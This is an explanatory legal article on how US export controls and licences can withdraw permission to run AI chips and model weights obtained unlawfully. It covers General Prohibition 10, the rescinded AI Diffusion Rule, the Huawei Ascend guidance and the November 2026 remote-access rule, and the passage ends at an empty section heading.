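# Withdrawing Permission to Run AI Models and Chips Obtained in Breach of Export or Licensing Rules

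## What an operating permission is and how it can be breached

An operating permission is the legal right to run a particular AI model or computer chip for a particular use. Governments grant or refuse it through export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may leave a country and where they may go. Companies grant it through contracts and copyright licences. A holder who breaks either kind of rule can lose the right, but the chip or model file usually keeps working.

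Much of the law on this subject is American. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. The EAR still apply after an item leaves the United States. They cover its reexport from one foreign country to another and its "transfer (in-country)", which is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. They also cover some foreign-made products produced with US technology or US-controlled equipment.

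### Weights, chips and hosting

For legal purposes, an AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, describes them as "the numerical parameters that encode an AI model's intelligence". During training, a program runs the model over enormous quantities of text or other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. After training, the finished model is deployed to answer requests.

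Both stages use computing power. Regulators measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it took, and the best-known threshold in US rules is 10^26. They measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), a BIS formula for how much computing a chip can do. For the quotas BIS set in January 2025, 790 million TPP corresponded to roughly 50,000 high-end AI processors, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), which works out to about 15,800 TPP per processor.

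A chip obtained in breach of the rules is a physical object in one place at a time, and only a handful of factories can make another. Model weights are a file that anyone with access can copy without removing the original, and the owner may never notice. Whoever has a readable copy and enough chips can run the model without further help from the developer.

Many users never get a copy of the model because the developer hosts it. The developer keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. Data centres offer computing power in the same way. The industry calls this remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the underlying hardware, software or technology.

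### Owning, holding, having permission, being able

Someone can own a chip or model, hold it, have permission to run it for a particular use, or be able to run it, and each of these can be true or false independently of the others. Arguments about withdrawal go wrong when people confuse them. An owner may own the item itself, or the copyright or trade secret in it. A holder has the chip in their building or the file on their disk. Being able to run model weights takes a readable file, enough chips and working software.

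A thief who copies a secret model can run it but has neither ownership nor permission. A company that downloads a published model usually has a copy and permission to use it on stated terms, while the developer keeps any copyright that exists. A customer using a hosted model has permission but no copy, so its use ends immediately if the host cuts the connection. Similarly, in company law, a shareholder can keep shares but lose the power to vote them.

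The difference between owning a chip and using it has had large practical consequences. In the middle of this decade, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of such chips over the same period. BIS's published advice, as quoted by WilmerHale, had supported the arrangement, saying that the service of providing computing capacity lay outside the EAR because the provider was not sending the user any commodity, software or technology. On that reading, controls on a chip did not cover remote use of it. BIS departed from the reading in November 2026.

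### Three things called a licence

The word "licence" has three meanings here, and one server may depend on all three at once.

| | Who grants it | What it allows | What happens to the machine if it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | A government, in the US case usually BIS | Sending a controlled item to a given place, person or use | Nothing by itself |
| Software licence | The rights holder, often the developer | Copying or using software or weights on stated terms | Nothing by itself |
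| Technical licence | Whoever controls the signing key, normally the supplier | Nothing in law; it is a signed, expiring digital message that the chip or program checks | It stops, or runs with reduced functions |

Suppose a data centre buys a server and installs a model on it, and the server's chips need a new signed message from the supplier every month to keep running. If the supplier fails to send the message because of a billing mistake, the server stops even though its use is lawful. If BIS revokes the export licence, the use may become unlawful the same day, but the server will run until the end of the month, or indefinitely if the supplier keeps signing. The model's developer may also have ended the software licence, for example over an unpaid fee, without BIS knowing or the chips detecting it.

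Export law also permits some transactions without an individual licence. Under the EAR, licence exceptions are standing authorisations for defined classes of transaction, and they apply only while certain conditions hold. A company that relies on an exception but fails a condition has exported without permission, even if no one refused it permission.

### Five cases

Breaches come in many forms, but five cases cover the differences that matter for withdrawal.

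1. Smuggled chips. US rules require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company headquartered in one, wherever the chips end up. A dealer ships them without the licence, perhaps through a third country and under a false buyer's name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with a higher-than-normal risk of such diversion.

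2. Lawful chips, barred customer. A data centre imports its chips with every paper in order and later rents them to a company that could not have bought them. No chip moves. Since 19 November 2026 BIS has treated a change of this kind, above a set volume of computing power, as a transfer (in-country) that needs its own authorisation. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out, that can bring chips already installed abroad under a new requirement.

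3. Closed weights copied without permission. A developer keeps its weights secret and sells only hosted access. An intruder, an employee or a contractor copies the file, and the copy turns up on somebody else's machines. The developer still has its model and may have lost nothing except exclusivity.

4. Open weights used in breach of their licence. A developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, on terms that might forbid certain uses or require large companies to sign a separate agreement. A user obtains the file quite properly and then ignores the terms. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the point that developers lose control once they publish.

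5. A model trained on smuggled chips. A company uses hardware from case 1 to train a model of its own. It wrote the code, gathered the data and copied nobody's weights. The breach lies in the hardware, while the valuable product is a file that can move to other, lawful machines within hours.

Strictly speaking, only the barred customer and the open licence involve the loss of a permission that once existed, since the data centre and the downloader both began by complying with the rules. The buyer of smuggled chips and the holder of a stolen model never had permission, so an authority or a rights holder instead takes away their ability to keep using the chips or model. The model trained on smuggled chips is harder to classify. Its developer had no right to the chips but may not have needed anyone's permission to run a model it had made itself. The breach involving the chips affects the weights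 only if some rule extends it to them.

Actual disputes will often involve more than one of these. If a company ran copied weights on rented chips in a third country, for example, the developer, the chip rental company and BIS would each have a different complaint.

### What any withdrawal needs

Ending a use takes four steps, and a failure at any one of them leaves the user where it was.

There has to be a rule that makes the use itself unlawful. Many laws punish obtaining an item but don't cover what the holder does with it afterwards. A smuggler commits an offence at the border, but a separate prohibition is needed to cover the company running the chips two years later. US export law has one, General Prohibition 10, which forbids using or otherwise dealing in an item that one knows to be involved in an export violation. For open weights, the rule may be just a term in a private licence,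 which only the rights holder can invoke.

Then someone must prove that the rule covers this particular chip or copy of a model. A chip has a serial number and a sales history, though a smuggler may have obscured them, while a weights file has neither. A stolen closed model may still be identifiable, because no lawful copies should exist outside the developer's control. With a published model, thousands of people may lawfully hold the same file, so the claimant has to show that this particular user did something forbidden with it. Complaints about training are even harder to prove, because the evidence is in the records of the machines that did the work, and those records may be in a country that will not hand them over.

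The third requirement is a way to stop the use. Police or customs officers can seize a chip, a court can order a company to cease, a host can close an account, and a supplier can let a technical licence lapse. Each of these requires physical access to the machine, legal authority over whoever runs it, or a technical connection to it. An agency with none of these has to rely on leverage. The November 2026 rule gives foreign data centres that were already serving barred customers 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says those that fail will "face future export restrictions". That threat applies to later shipments, so the chips already installed may keep running.

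Last, somebody has to decide what happens to the chips and model weights. A chip can be returned to the seller, sold to a lawful buyer or destroyed, or the authority can license the user to keep it, as BIS offers to do for those existing data centres. Weights are harder to deal with because deleting one copy doesn't affect the others, and the holder may already have used the model to build further models or sold services that other firms now depend on. An order to stop that doesn't cover the remaining copies makes it easier for the holder to start again from a backup.

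### The rise and removal of the US control on weights

The United States once wrote an export control for AI models themselves. On 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also restricted model weights by adding entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods and technology for which the EAR impose licence requirements by type. Jenner & Block calls the weight restrictions "first-of-its-kind", and Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) also calls them the first.

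The new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS could not measure how dangerous a model was from its file, so it used the computing power spent on training as a reasonable proxy for performance. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was about twice the computing power used for the most advanced models at the time, so the control covered no existing model when it was published.

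BIS left open-weight models out of the control. To close an obvious loophole, it did cover a developer who trained an open model further and kept the result secret, if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, on the sensible ground that restricting a closed model achieves little when an equally good one is free to download.

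Exporting weights above the line required a licence for every destination. BIS would presume denial for any recipient headquartered outside the United States and 18 close partners. Companies headquartered in those 19 places could use a licence exception if they were not located in an arms-embargoed country or Macau and the weights went into a facility that met set standards for computer and personnel security. A companion "foreign direct product rule" extended the control to closed weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to US controls, whether or not they had bought the chips honestly. This rule was still the closest US export law has come to directly addressing models trained on smuggled chips, because it made the status of the weights depend on the chips used to train them.

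None of this was ever put into practice. The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply and a year from publication to meet the security standards. Industry and several allied governments objected, and in April seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw it. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and would not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how unclear it was during that period which parts of the rule still applied.

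On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule as part of its rule on remote access. The new rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules had "AI", following an executive order that changed the term. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rescission removed the 4E091 entry, the foreign direct product rule for weights, and the licence exception that accompanied them. Some of the chip provisions survived. The new rule is interim and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the text may change, but it does not propose a new control on weights.

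4E091 was the first entry on the US control list for AI model weights, and BIS did not replace it, so the list now has none. An exporter can therefore no longer use the list to determine from a closed model's training size that it needs a licence. Controls based on an item's use or recipient can still apply to models that are not on the list. The executive branch has also acted on particular models directly. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House had Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two hosted models for some weeks.

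The change affects the five cases differently. Controls on smuggled chips and on chips rented to a barred customer are unchanged or tighter, because the chip entries remain and the rule on remote access adds to them. Nothing changed for open weights, which 4E091 never covered. A developer whose closed weights have been copied and taken abroad has lost the potential help of export law. Under the old entry, an unlicensed export of a large enough model would have broken US export law whatever the developer chose to do about it. Now the developer must look first to trade-secret law, copyright and contract. For a model trained on smuggled chips, the one provision that linked the finished weights to the chips has gone, so a regulator has clear grounds to act against the chips but much weaker grounds to act against the weights.

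## Why using an unlawfully exported item is itself a violation

The grounds for acting against smuggled chips come mostly from one paragraph of the EAR, General Prohibition 10. Under that rule, a smuggled chip does not gain the same status as a lawfully exported one once it is installed and running.

### What General Prohibition 10 requires

The tenth prohibition in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* covers buying, selling, moving, storing, hiding, lending, financing and using an item, and its list of acts ends with "or otherwise service". It applies if the item is subject to the EAR, if a violation connected with it has occurred, is about to occur or is intended, and if the person knows this.

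"Subject to the EAR" describes an item, not a person, so General Prohibition 10 still applies to an American AI chip when a foreigner has it. General Prohibition 7, on support for weapons programmes, applies only to a "U.S. person", but BIS put no such limit on General Prohibition 10. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR on violations and penalties, describes the ban as also reaching "a non-U.S. Third Party".

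The original export violation can be of almost any kind, including shipping without a licence, breaking a licence condition or lying about the buyer. Someone else may have committed it years earlier, with no involvement from the current user.

Most disputes are likely to be about knowledge. The EAR definition includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true, and investigators can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded what they knew or avoided finding out. A data centre manager who buys restricted chips at an unusual price from an unknown company without asking questions may therefore "know" in the legal sense. The definition has been in the EAR since 1996, but BIS has begun to rely on it more. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design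 software, over sales to China, in which the BIS part depended on what the company had reason to know. That case concerned exports rather than later use, but the definition is the same.

The penalties part of the EAR repeats the ban and also forbids negotiating such a deal. BIS can impose a civil fine or a denial order, which cuts the named person off from items subject to the EAR and restricts other people's dealings with them. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison for an individual. No licence exception covers General Prohibition 10, and no one can keep relying on a licence or exception after BIS has notified them of its suspension or revocation.

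### Who is caught when chips are smuggled

Suppose the smuggled chips in the first case reached a company in China, which is still running them two years later. The dealer broke the law by shipping them, but General Prohibition 10 can also apply to several people who had nothing to do with the shipment.

The operator is the clearest case because it both uses and stores the chips. If it arranged the purchase under a false name, it knew about the violation from the start. If it bought the chips in good faith and learned of the violation later, its earlier use did not break the knowledge-based rule. But the rule has no exemption for good-faith buyers, so each further day of use is a potential violation.

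Replacing a failed part in one of the servers counts as servicing the item, which the prohibition lists. Software support is a less obvious case. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) reports that BIS officials have taken the position that updating software counts as servicing a chip if the software supports the chip's use. They said this about Chinese-designed chips, but the same logic would apply to a smuggled American one. A supplier that recognised a smuggled chip's serial number and kept sending it updates would then risk violating the prohibition itself.

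The ban can also apply to lenders, because "finance" is one of the acts it prohibits. A bank that pays for the servers, or takes them as security for a new loan, likely violates the ban if it knows they were unlawfully exported. A general business loan to the same company is less likely to violate it, because the money may have paid for something else.

It is less clear whether a cloud customer, who only rents time on the chips, commits a violation. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's old advice that renting out computing capacity is not an export to a January 2009 opinion, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. But General Prohibition 10 does not require a new export. If the chip arrived unlawfully, using it is enough, and sending it work looks like use in the ordinary sense of the word. A customer could still cite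 the old advice, but ignorance would usually be a better defence, since a customer sees an account and perhaps the name of a chip model, but seldom the purchase records.

The ban matters even when the operator is out of reach. A company in China can ignore BIS, but its bank or repair contractor may have American business to lose. BIS used this leverage after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in violation of the EAR and warned that servicing them in any way required authorisation. The list eventually named hundreds of aircraft, and BIS said it effectively grounded them for international flights from Russia. Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, explains that the list immediately gave the whole industry the knowledge of a violation that the prohibition requires. Until then, BIS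 had mostly applied the prohibition to companies that reported their own mistakes.

Chips are less exposed to this kind of pressure. An airliner needs fuel and inspections at foreign airports, while a server can stay in one building for its whole working life. An operator that can find spare parts and make do with old software may keep the server running for years without help from anyone who fears BIS enforcement.

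### The Huawei Ascend guidance

On 13 May 2025, BIS applied the method it had used for aircraft to chips in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). The guidance concerns advanced AI chips designed by Chinese companies, not smuggled American products. It names the Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples of chips presumptively within the prohibition. It covers any chip that meets the performance criteria of 3A090, the US control entry for advanced AI chips, if its designer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

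It takes several steps to get from a Chinese chip to a breach of American law.

1. The designer probably used US software or technology, or the factory probably used equipment derived from it, or both. Under the foreign direct product rules, which extend the EAR to some goods made abroad with American technology, the chip is then likely to be subject to the EAR.
2. If so, someone probably needed a BIS licence to send the design files to the factory, and again to send the finished chips back to the designer or seller. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign parties, could also have triggered a requirement.
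3. Unless BIS granted those licences, making the chip probably involved at least one violation.
4. Anyone who has read the guidance is now aware of a high probability of that violation, which is what "knowledge" means.

BIS is well placed to make the third inference because it issues the licences and can check its own files, which an outside user can't do. BIS told anyone planning to deal with such a chip to first confirm with the supplier that both the transfer of the production technology and the delivery of the chip were authorised. A supplier without licences can't confirm this, so for most users the advice amounts to avoiding these chips. However, BIS will not pursue a party that obtains a chip solely to analyse or test what it can do, for instance by taking it apart.

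BIS's guidance says that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US controls and "could result" in enforcement. BIS reportedly went further in its first press announcement, stating that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, and then replaced that statement with a milder one. The words "anywhere in the world" do not appear in the guidance. The change made BIS sound less certain but did not narrow the geographic reach, because the guidance is still a notice to companies "in the United States and abroad". Later that month, China's Commerce Ministry responded that anybody who carried out the US measures, or helped to, could be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A multinational with offices in both countries could therefore face penalties in the US for using Huawei's chips and in China for refusing to use them.

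The guidance's legal force is debatable. It is not a regulation, and it did not change the elements of General Prohibition 10. Its direct effect is on whether a company can be shown to have known of a violation. In a contested case, BIS should still have to show that the chip was subject to the EAR and that a violation actually occurred. The guidance addresses both points only in terms of likelihood and gives no evidence about any particular chip. Lichtenbaum describes companies as more exposed in practice, since a company that cannot show that BIS authorised a chip's production may be found liable.

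Lichtenbaum is more sceptical about the acts BIS says it will pursue. In meetings with industry groups, officials said they would treat most activities connected with these chips as raising an issue. One example was a company that exports a component which somebody else then builds into a server containing an Ascend chip. He calls the legal basis for this "unclear", because the exporter is arguably not using or servicing the chip. He seems right about the component, but the officials' other example, software updates that support the chip, fits more easily within the ordinary meaning of "service".

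### How continued use can become lawful

BIS can authorise dealings in an item that General Prohibition 10 would otherwise forbid, and section 764.5(g) of the EAR sets out how to request that authorisation.

A data centre operator in Singapore that discovers a reseller lied to get some of its servers out of the United States can notify BIS's enforcement office and ask for permission to keep using them. A company that broke the rules itself can make the same request when it files a voluntary self-disclosure, the formal report of its own violation. The request must explain how and when the violation happened, identify the items and their value, name everyone it covers, and list the activities the company wants to carry out. If BIS agrees, those future activities are no longer violations, but the company is still liable for any earlier violations. It may also need a separate licence to move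 the servers to another country or hand them to a new user.

BIS holds that a company that has disclosed a violation "knows that a violation may have occurred", so the ban applies to it from then on. Section 764.5(g) sets no deadline for BIS to reply to a request. An operator that follows the rules strictly would have to switch off the machines while it waits, which is expensive because the hardware loses value quickly. Not reporting is also risky, since BIS treats a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as an aggravating factor. The simplest option is to return the items to the United States, which only requires notifying the enforcement office.

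When the comprehensive US embargo on Libya ended on 29 April 2004, equipment that people had shipped there illegally before that date stayed under the ban on dealing with unlawfully exported items. BIS therefore wrote a special section for what it called "installed base" items. People could use or service less sensitive equipment without a licence but had to report, within 90 days of first doing so, what they knew about how it reached Libya. More sensitive equipment needed a licence, and BIS would consider applications favourably for civil purposes and generally refuse them for military or police purposes. Anyone who had taken part in the original illegal shipment could not use this arrangement and had to go through self-disclosure.

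### The "bona fide operators" of May 2026

In 2026, BIS answered a similar question about AI chips in one sentence. A licence requirement for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, had taken effect on 17 November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved the requirement for the most powerful class of these chips into its own worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

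According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026), the licence requirement still applied. Anyone who had assumed otherwise had probably exported chips illegally, and those chips were already in data centres. Normally, by telling the operators about the requirement, BIS could have given them the knowledge that General Prohibition 10 requires, and they would have had to stop using the chips.

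BIS prevented that outcome by writing that "bona fide operators" of data centres whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR need not, "until further notice", stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of the chips because of the guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads this as apparent relief from General Prohibition 10.

BIS decided not to withdraw permission, even though some of these operators may never have had permission in the strict sense. It had a rule against the use and had supplied the knowledge that triggers it, but it let the use continue. It did not issue licences, which would have given the operators a more secure legal position. They have something closer to forbearance, which BIS can end with another notice. The decision may have been sensible, because BIS had caused some of the confusion, and an order to shut down would have hit companies that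 had made an honest mistake as well as those that had exploited the uncertainty.

BIS did not define "bona fide operators", and Baker McKenzie notes that the term could cover several kinds of business involved in a data centre. The building's owner, the company that runs the machines and the tenant that owns them may all be different. It is also unclear whether good faith means honesty at the time of purchase or simply running a genuine data centre. The Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia is presumably the sort of operator BIS had in mind, since the licence requirement concerns companies like it, but the guidance leaves this unclear.

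The allowance also names operators, so an independent repair firm may not be covered unless "servicing" extends to it. The list of permitted activities does not include selling the chips or borrowing against them, although one could argue that disposal includes a sale. The word "ongoing" suggests that the allowance is limited to existing operations, and Baker McKenzie advises operators to check their position again when they take on clients or add capacity. An operator that knows of a separate offence, such as a forged end-user statement, gets no protection, because BIS excused only the consequences of its own guidance.

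BIS wrote this kind of permission more precisely in the Libyan arrangement, which specified the goods and the cut-off date, required reports and excluded the people who had broken the law. The 2026 sentence does none of this. The phrase "until further notice" has also become harder to interpret since BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, which claimed that some earlier data centre deployments for Chinese customers had needed a licence all along. Morrison Foerster considers that claim contestable.

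### Whether a model trained on smuggled chips is covered

In the fifth case in the previous section, a company trains its own model on smuggled chips. General Prohibition 10 would cover the model's weights only if they met the same conditions as any other item, so the illegality does not automatically pass from the chips to the model. Two of those conditions are hard for the weights to meet.

The company breached General Prohibition 10 by training the model on the chips, because the chips were subject to the EAR, someone had exported them unlawfully, and the company knew. Running the finished model on the same machines is also a breach, and BIS can punish the company for both. It is less clear what happens when the company copies the weights to lawful machines and runs them there.

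The prohibition applies to the weights only if they are themselves subject to the EAR. A model trained in China by a Chinese company on its own code is not of US origin, but it could still be covered if it contained enough controlled American content. Under General Prohibition 2, some foreign-made goods need a licence if they incorporate more than a *de minimis* (minimum) share of controlled US-origin content. Weights do not contain any part of the chip that computed them, so the chip does not count towards that share. If the company had started from an American developer's secret weights, the result would contain some US content, but the rule counts only controlled content, and the control list no longer has an entry for weights.

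That leaves the foreign direct product rules, which depend on how an item was made rather than what it contains. They offer the regulator's best analogy, because BIS treats Ascend chips as subject to the EAR partly on the ground that the factory equipment that made them descends from American technology, and one could say that AI chips are the factory equipment for weights. But each rule has a defined scope. Section 734.9(h), which BIS kept in November 2026, covers advanced computing items such as the chips themselves. Section 734.9(l) covered weights, but BIS deleted it at the same time, according to Holland & Knight. A government lawyer could still try to argue that another of the remaining rules covers weights, but this is harder because BIS evidently thought a separate provision for them was worth writing in 2025.

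Even if the weights were subject to the EAR, there would have to be a violation "in connection with the item". The smuggling was connected with the chips, but whether it was also connected with the weights depends on how broadly one reads the phrase. The argument for a broad reading is that the model might not exist without the smuggled chips, and a company that keeps the model keeps most of what it gained from breaking the law. But the same reasoning would cover every engineering design or weather forecast produced on a smuggled server, with no obvious limit.

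BIS's approach to the Ascend chips also points towards the narrower reading. The agency looked for unlicensed transfers of the chips and their design files, and did not argue that a breach involving the factory's equipment automatically tainted everything the factory produced. The equivalent for a model would be an unlicensed transfer of the weights, which section 734.9(l) and the entry for weights could have made unlawful. Without those provisions, a transfer of foreign-trained weights is unlikely to break the EAR unless there is another basis for jurisdiction.

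Under the current text, General Prohibition 10 probably does not cover the weights once they are off the smuggled chips. Even under the deleted provision, the company could have avoided the restriction by publishing the weights. BIS can still act against the company, for instance with a denial order that cuts it off from American chips and software. That would make the next model harder to train, but the company could keep running the one it has.

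## Withdrawing authorisation from chips already installed

General Prohibition 10 only applies once someone has broken the export rules, so BIS cannot use it against a data centre that imported its chips lawfully and later rents them to a company that could not have bought them. BIS's older tools don't help much either, because most of them control future deliveries. With the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS tries to control what owners do with chips they already have.

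### The older tools and what each one stops

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an export licence without notice. If a licence covers 5,000 chips and BIS revokes it after the exporter has shipped 2,000, the exporter cannot ship the other 3,000, but the export of the first 2,000 remains lawful because the licence was valid when they shipped. Whether the buyer may keep using those 2,000 chips depends on the licence conditions, some of which can bind the buyer after delivery. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, makes approval to send certain chips to China depend partly on customer checks by the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access. A buyer that skipped these checks would be in breach even if BIS never revoked the licence.

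Under the validated end-user programme, BIS vets a named facility once, and suppliers can then send it agreed items without applying for a licence each time. BIS can also withdraw this status. Removals from the programme appeared in the Federal Register on 5 December 2024, alongside new Entity List entries and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A facility that loses the status keeps its installed machines, but it can no longer count on getting parts for them without a licence application. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule also abolished the version of the programme that BIS had created for data centres.

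Once BIS puts a data centre operator on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it the items named in the listing, usually everything subject to the EAR. The requirement covers new servers, spare parts and any software updates that are themselves subject to the EAR, but the operator can still run the chips it lawfully has. Because the list names particular companies, an operator can try to buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's effect to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the extension about six weeks later. Federal Register (2025) gives 9 November 2026 as the end of the suspension, so a supplier should check whether BIS has renewed it before treating an unlisted subsidiary as free of controls.

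A denial order comes closest to withdrawing equipment that is already installed. The standard terms bar the named company from taking part in transactions involving US exports subject to the EAR. They also forbid anyone else to install, maintain, repair, modify or test such an item while the company has it. If BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary order without a hearing, initially for up to 180 days. In April 2018 BIS activated a denial order against the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and within a month the company announced that its main operations had ceased. But ZTE needed a constant supply of American components for the products it sold. A data centre operator under the same order could keep running its installed chips until they failed, though it could not expand and would struggle to fix breakdowns.

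### What the November 2026 rule covers

The new rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are destined for a data centre that gives certain foreign companies more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power. BIS (2026) said in its press release that it wanted to stop companies getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

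The rule covers the chips in control entry 3A090, the computers in 4A090 that contain them, and some related products, software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which has its own line in 3A090. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule. Morrison Foerster explains that a reseller who knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content.

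A customer is covered if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) gives the number as 22. The rule applies wherever the customer itself is located, so the Dutch subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is covered.

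The data centre, however, must be outside the United States. Chips in Virginia have not been exported, and the EAR define a transfer (in-country) as a change within a foreign country. National Law Review (2026) concludes that the rule does not by its terms apply to computing power rented from an American facility. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power in Virginia that it would need BIS's approval to rent in Norway. That is odd if the aim is to limit Chinese access to computing power, although American authorities can monitor a data centre in Virginia more easily.

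The threshold adds up the TPP of all the chips to which covered customers have access. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. So 757 H100s come to 11,984,824, just under the line, and 758 come to 12,000,656. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

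| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. 758 H100s running continuously at 16-bit precision would need over four years to perform the 10^26 operations that BIS once used as its threshold for controlling model weights. The chip threshold is therefore far below the scale at which companies train the largest models. It will cover companies that adapt existing models or run them for customers, which fits BIS's stated aim of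 limiting both training and running.

TPP measures computing capacity, regardless of how long it is used. On a plain reading, a company that rents 758 H100s for a week has access to as much aggregate TPP as one that leases them for three years.

### How a lawful data centre crosses the line

Suppose an operator in Norway lawfully imported 4,000 H100s in 2024. One of its tenants, an Oslo games company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai, rents 500 of the chips, or 7,916,000 TPP, and the operator needs no licence to serve it. In March 2027 the tenant asks for 300 more, which would bring its total to 12,665,600 TPP.

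The operator needs a licence before it fills that order, even though no chip has to move. Under the BIS rule, a change from a permitted end use to a prohibited one is a transfer (in-country), and whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get authorisation. This applies even if the operator bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original export. The operator could offer the tenant 257 more chips without a licence, as long as it has no other covered customers. If it connects all 300 without a licence, it commits a violation, and General Prohibition 10 then applies to the chips involved, even though they entered Norway lawfully.

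A tenant can also become a covered customer without renting more chips. If a Norwegian company renting 800 H100s is bought by a Shanghai-based group, it becomes covered on the day the sale closes. The operator would then presumably need a licence as soon as it knew of the sale, even though its service had not changed.

The rule is less clear about how to count several small tenants. It refers to access by covered "companies", in the plural, and WilmerHale's description of the calculation suggests that their access counts together. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group, which would be enough only if BIS counted each group separately. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would be over the limit if counted together and well under it if counted separately. Until BIS clarifies this, it would be safer for operators to add them together.

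The threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing a tenant's chips between their own linked buildings. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest.

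The tenant may find it easier than the operator to avoid the threshold, because it could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies and stay below the threshold at every one. If it ran one job across all five sites, BIS might argue that the tenant itself had linked them, but that would stretch a definition that seems to be written for a data centre company's own network. Training a model across sites over ordinary internet connections is slow and awkward, so this gap is more useful to a company that wants to run many copies of a finished model.

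For chips in a foreign data centre, the operator is the party that can stop the use, by limiting or closing an account. Katten recommends that operators' contracts ban resale to covered companies and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. An operator that closes an account can rent the chips to someone else, so it loses only one customer's fees. Compliance would cost the owner of smuggled chips far more, because they would have to switch the chips off and lose their investment.

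### Knowing the customer's customers

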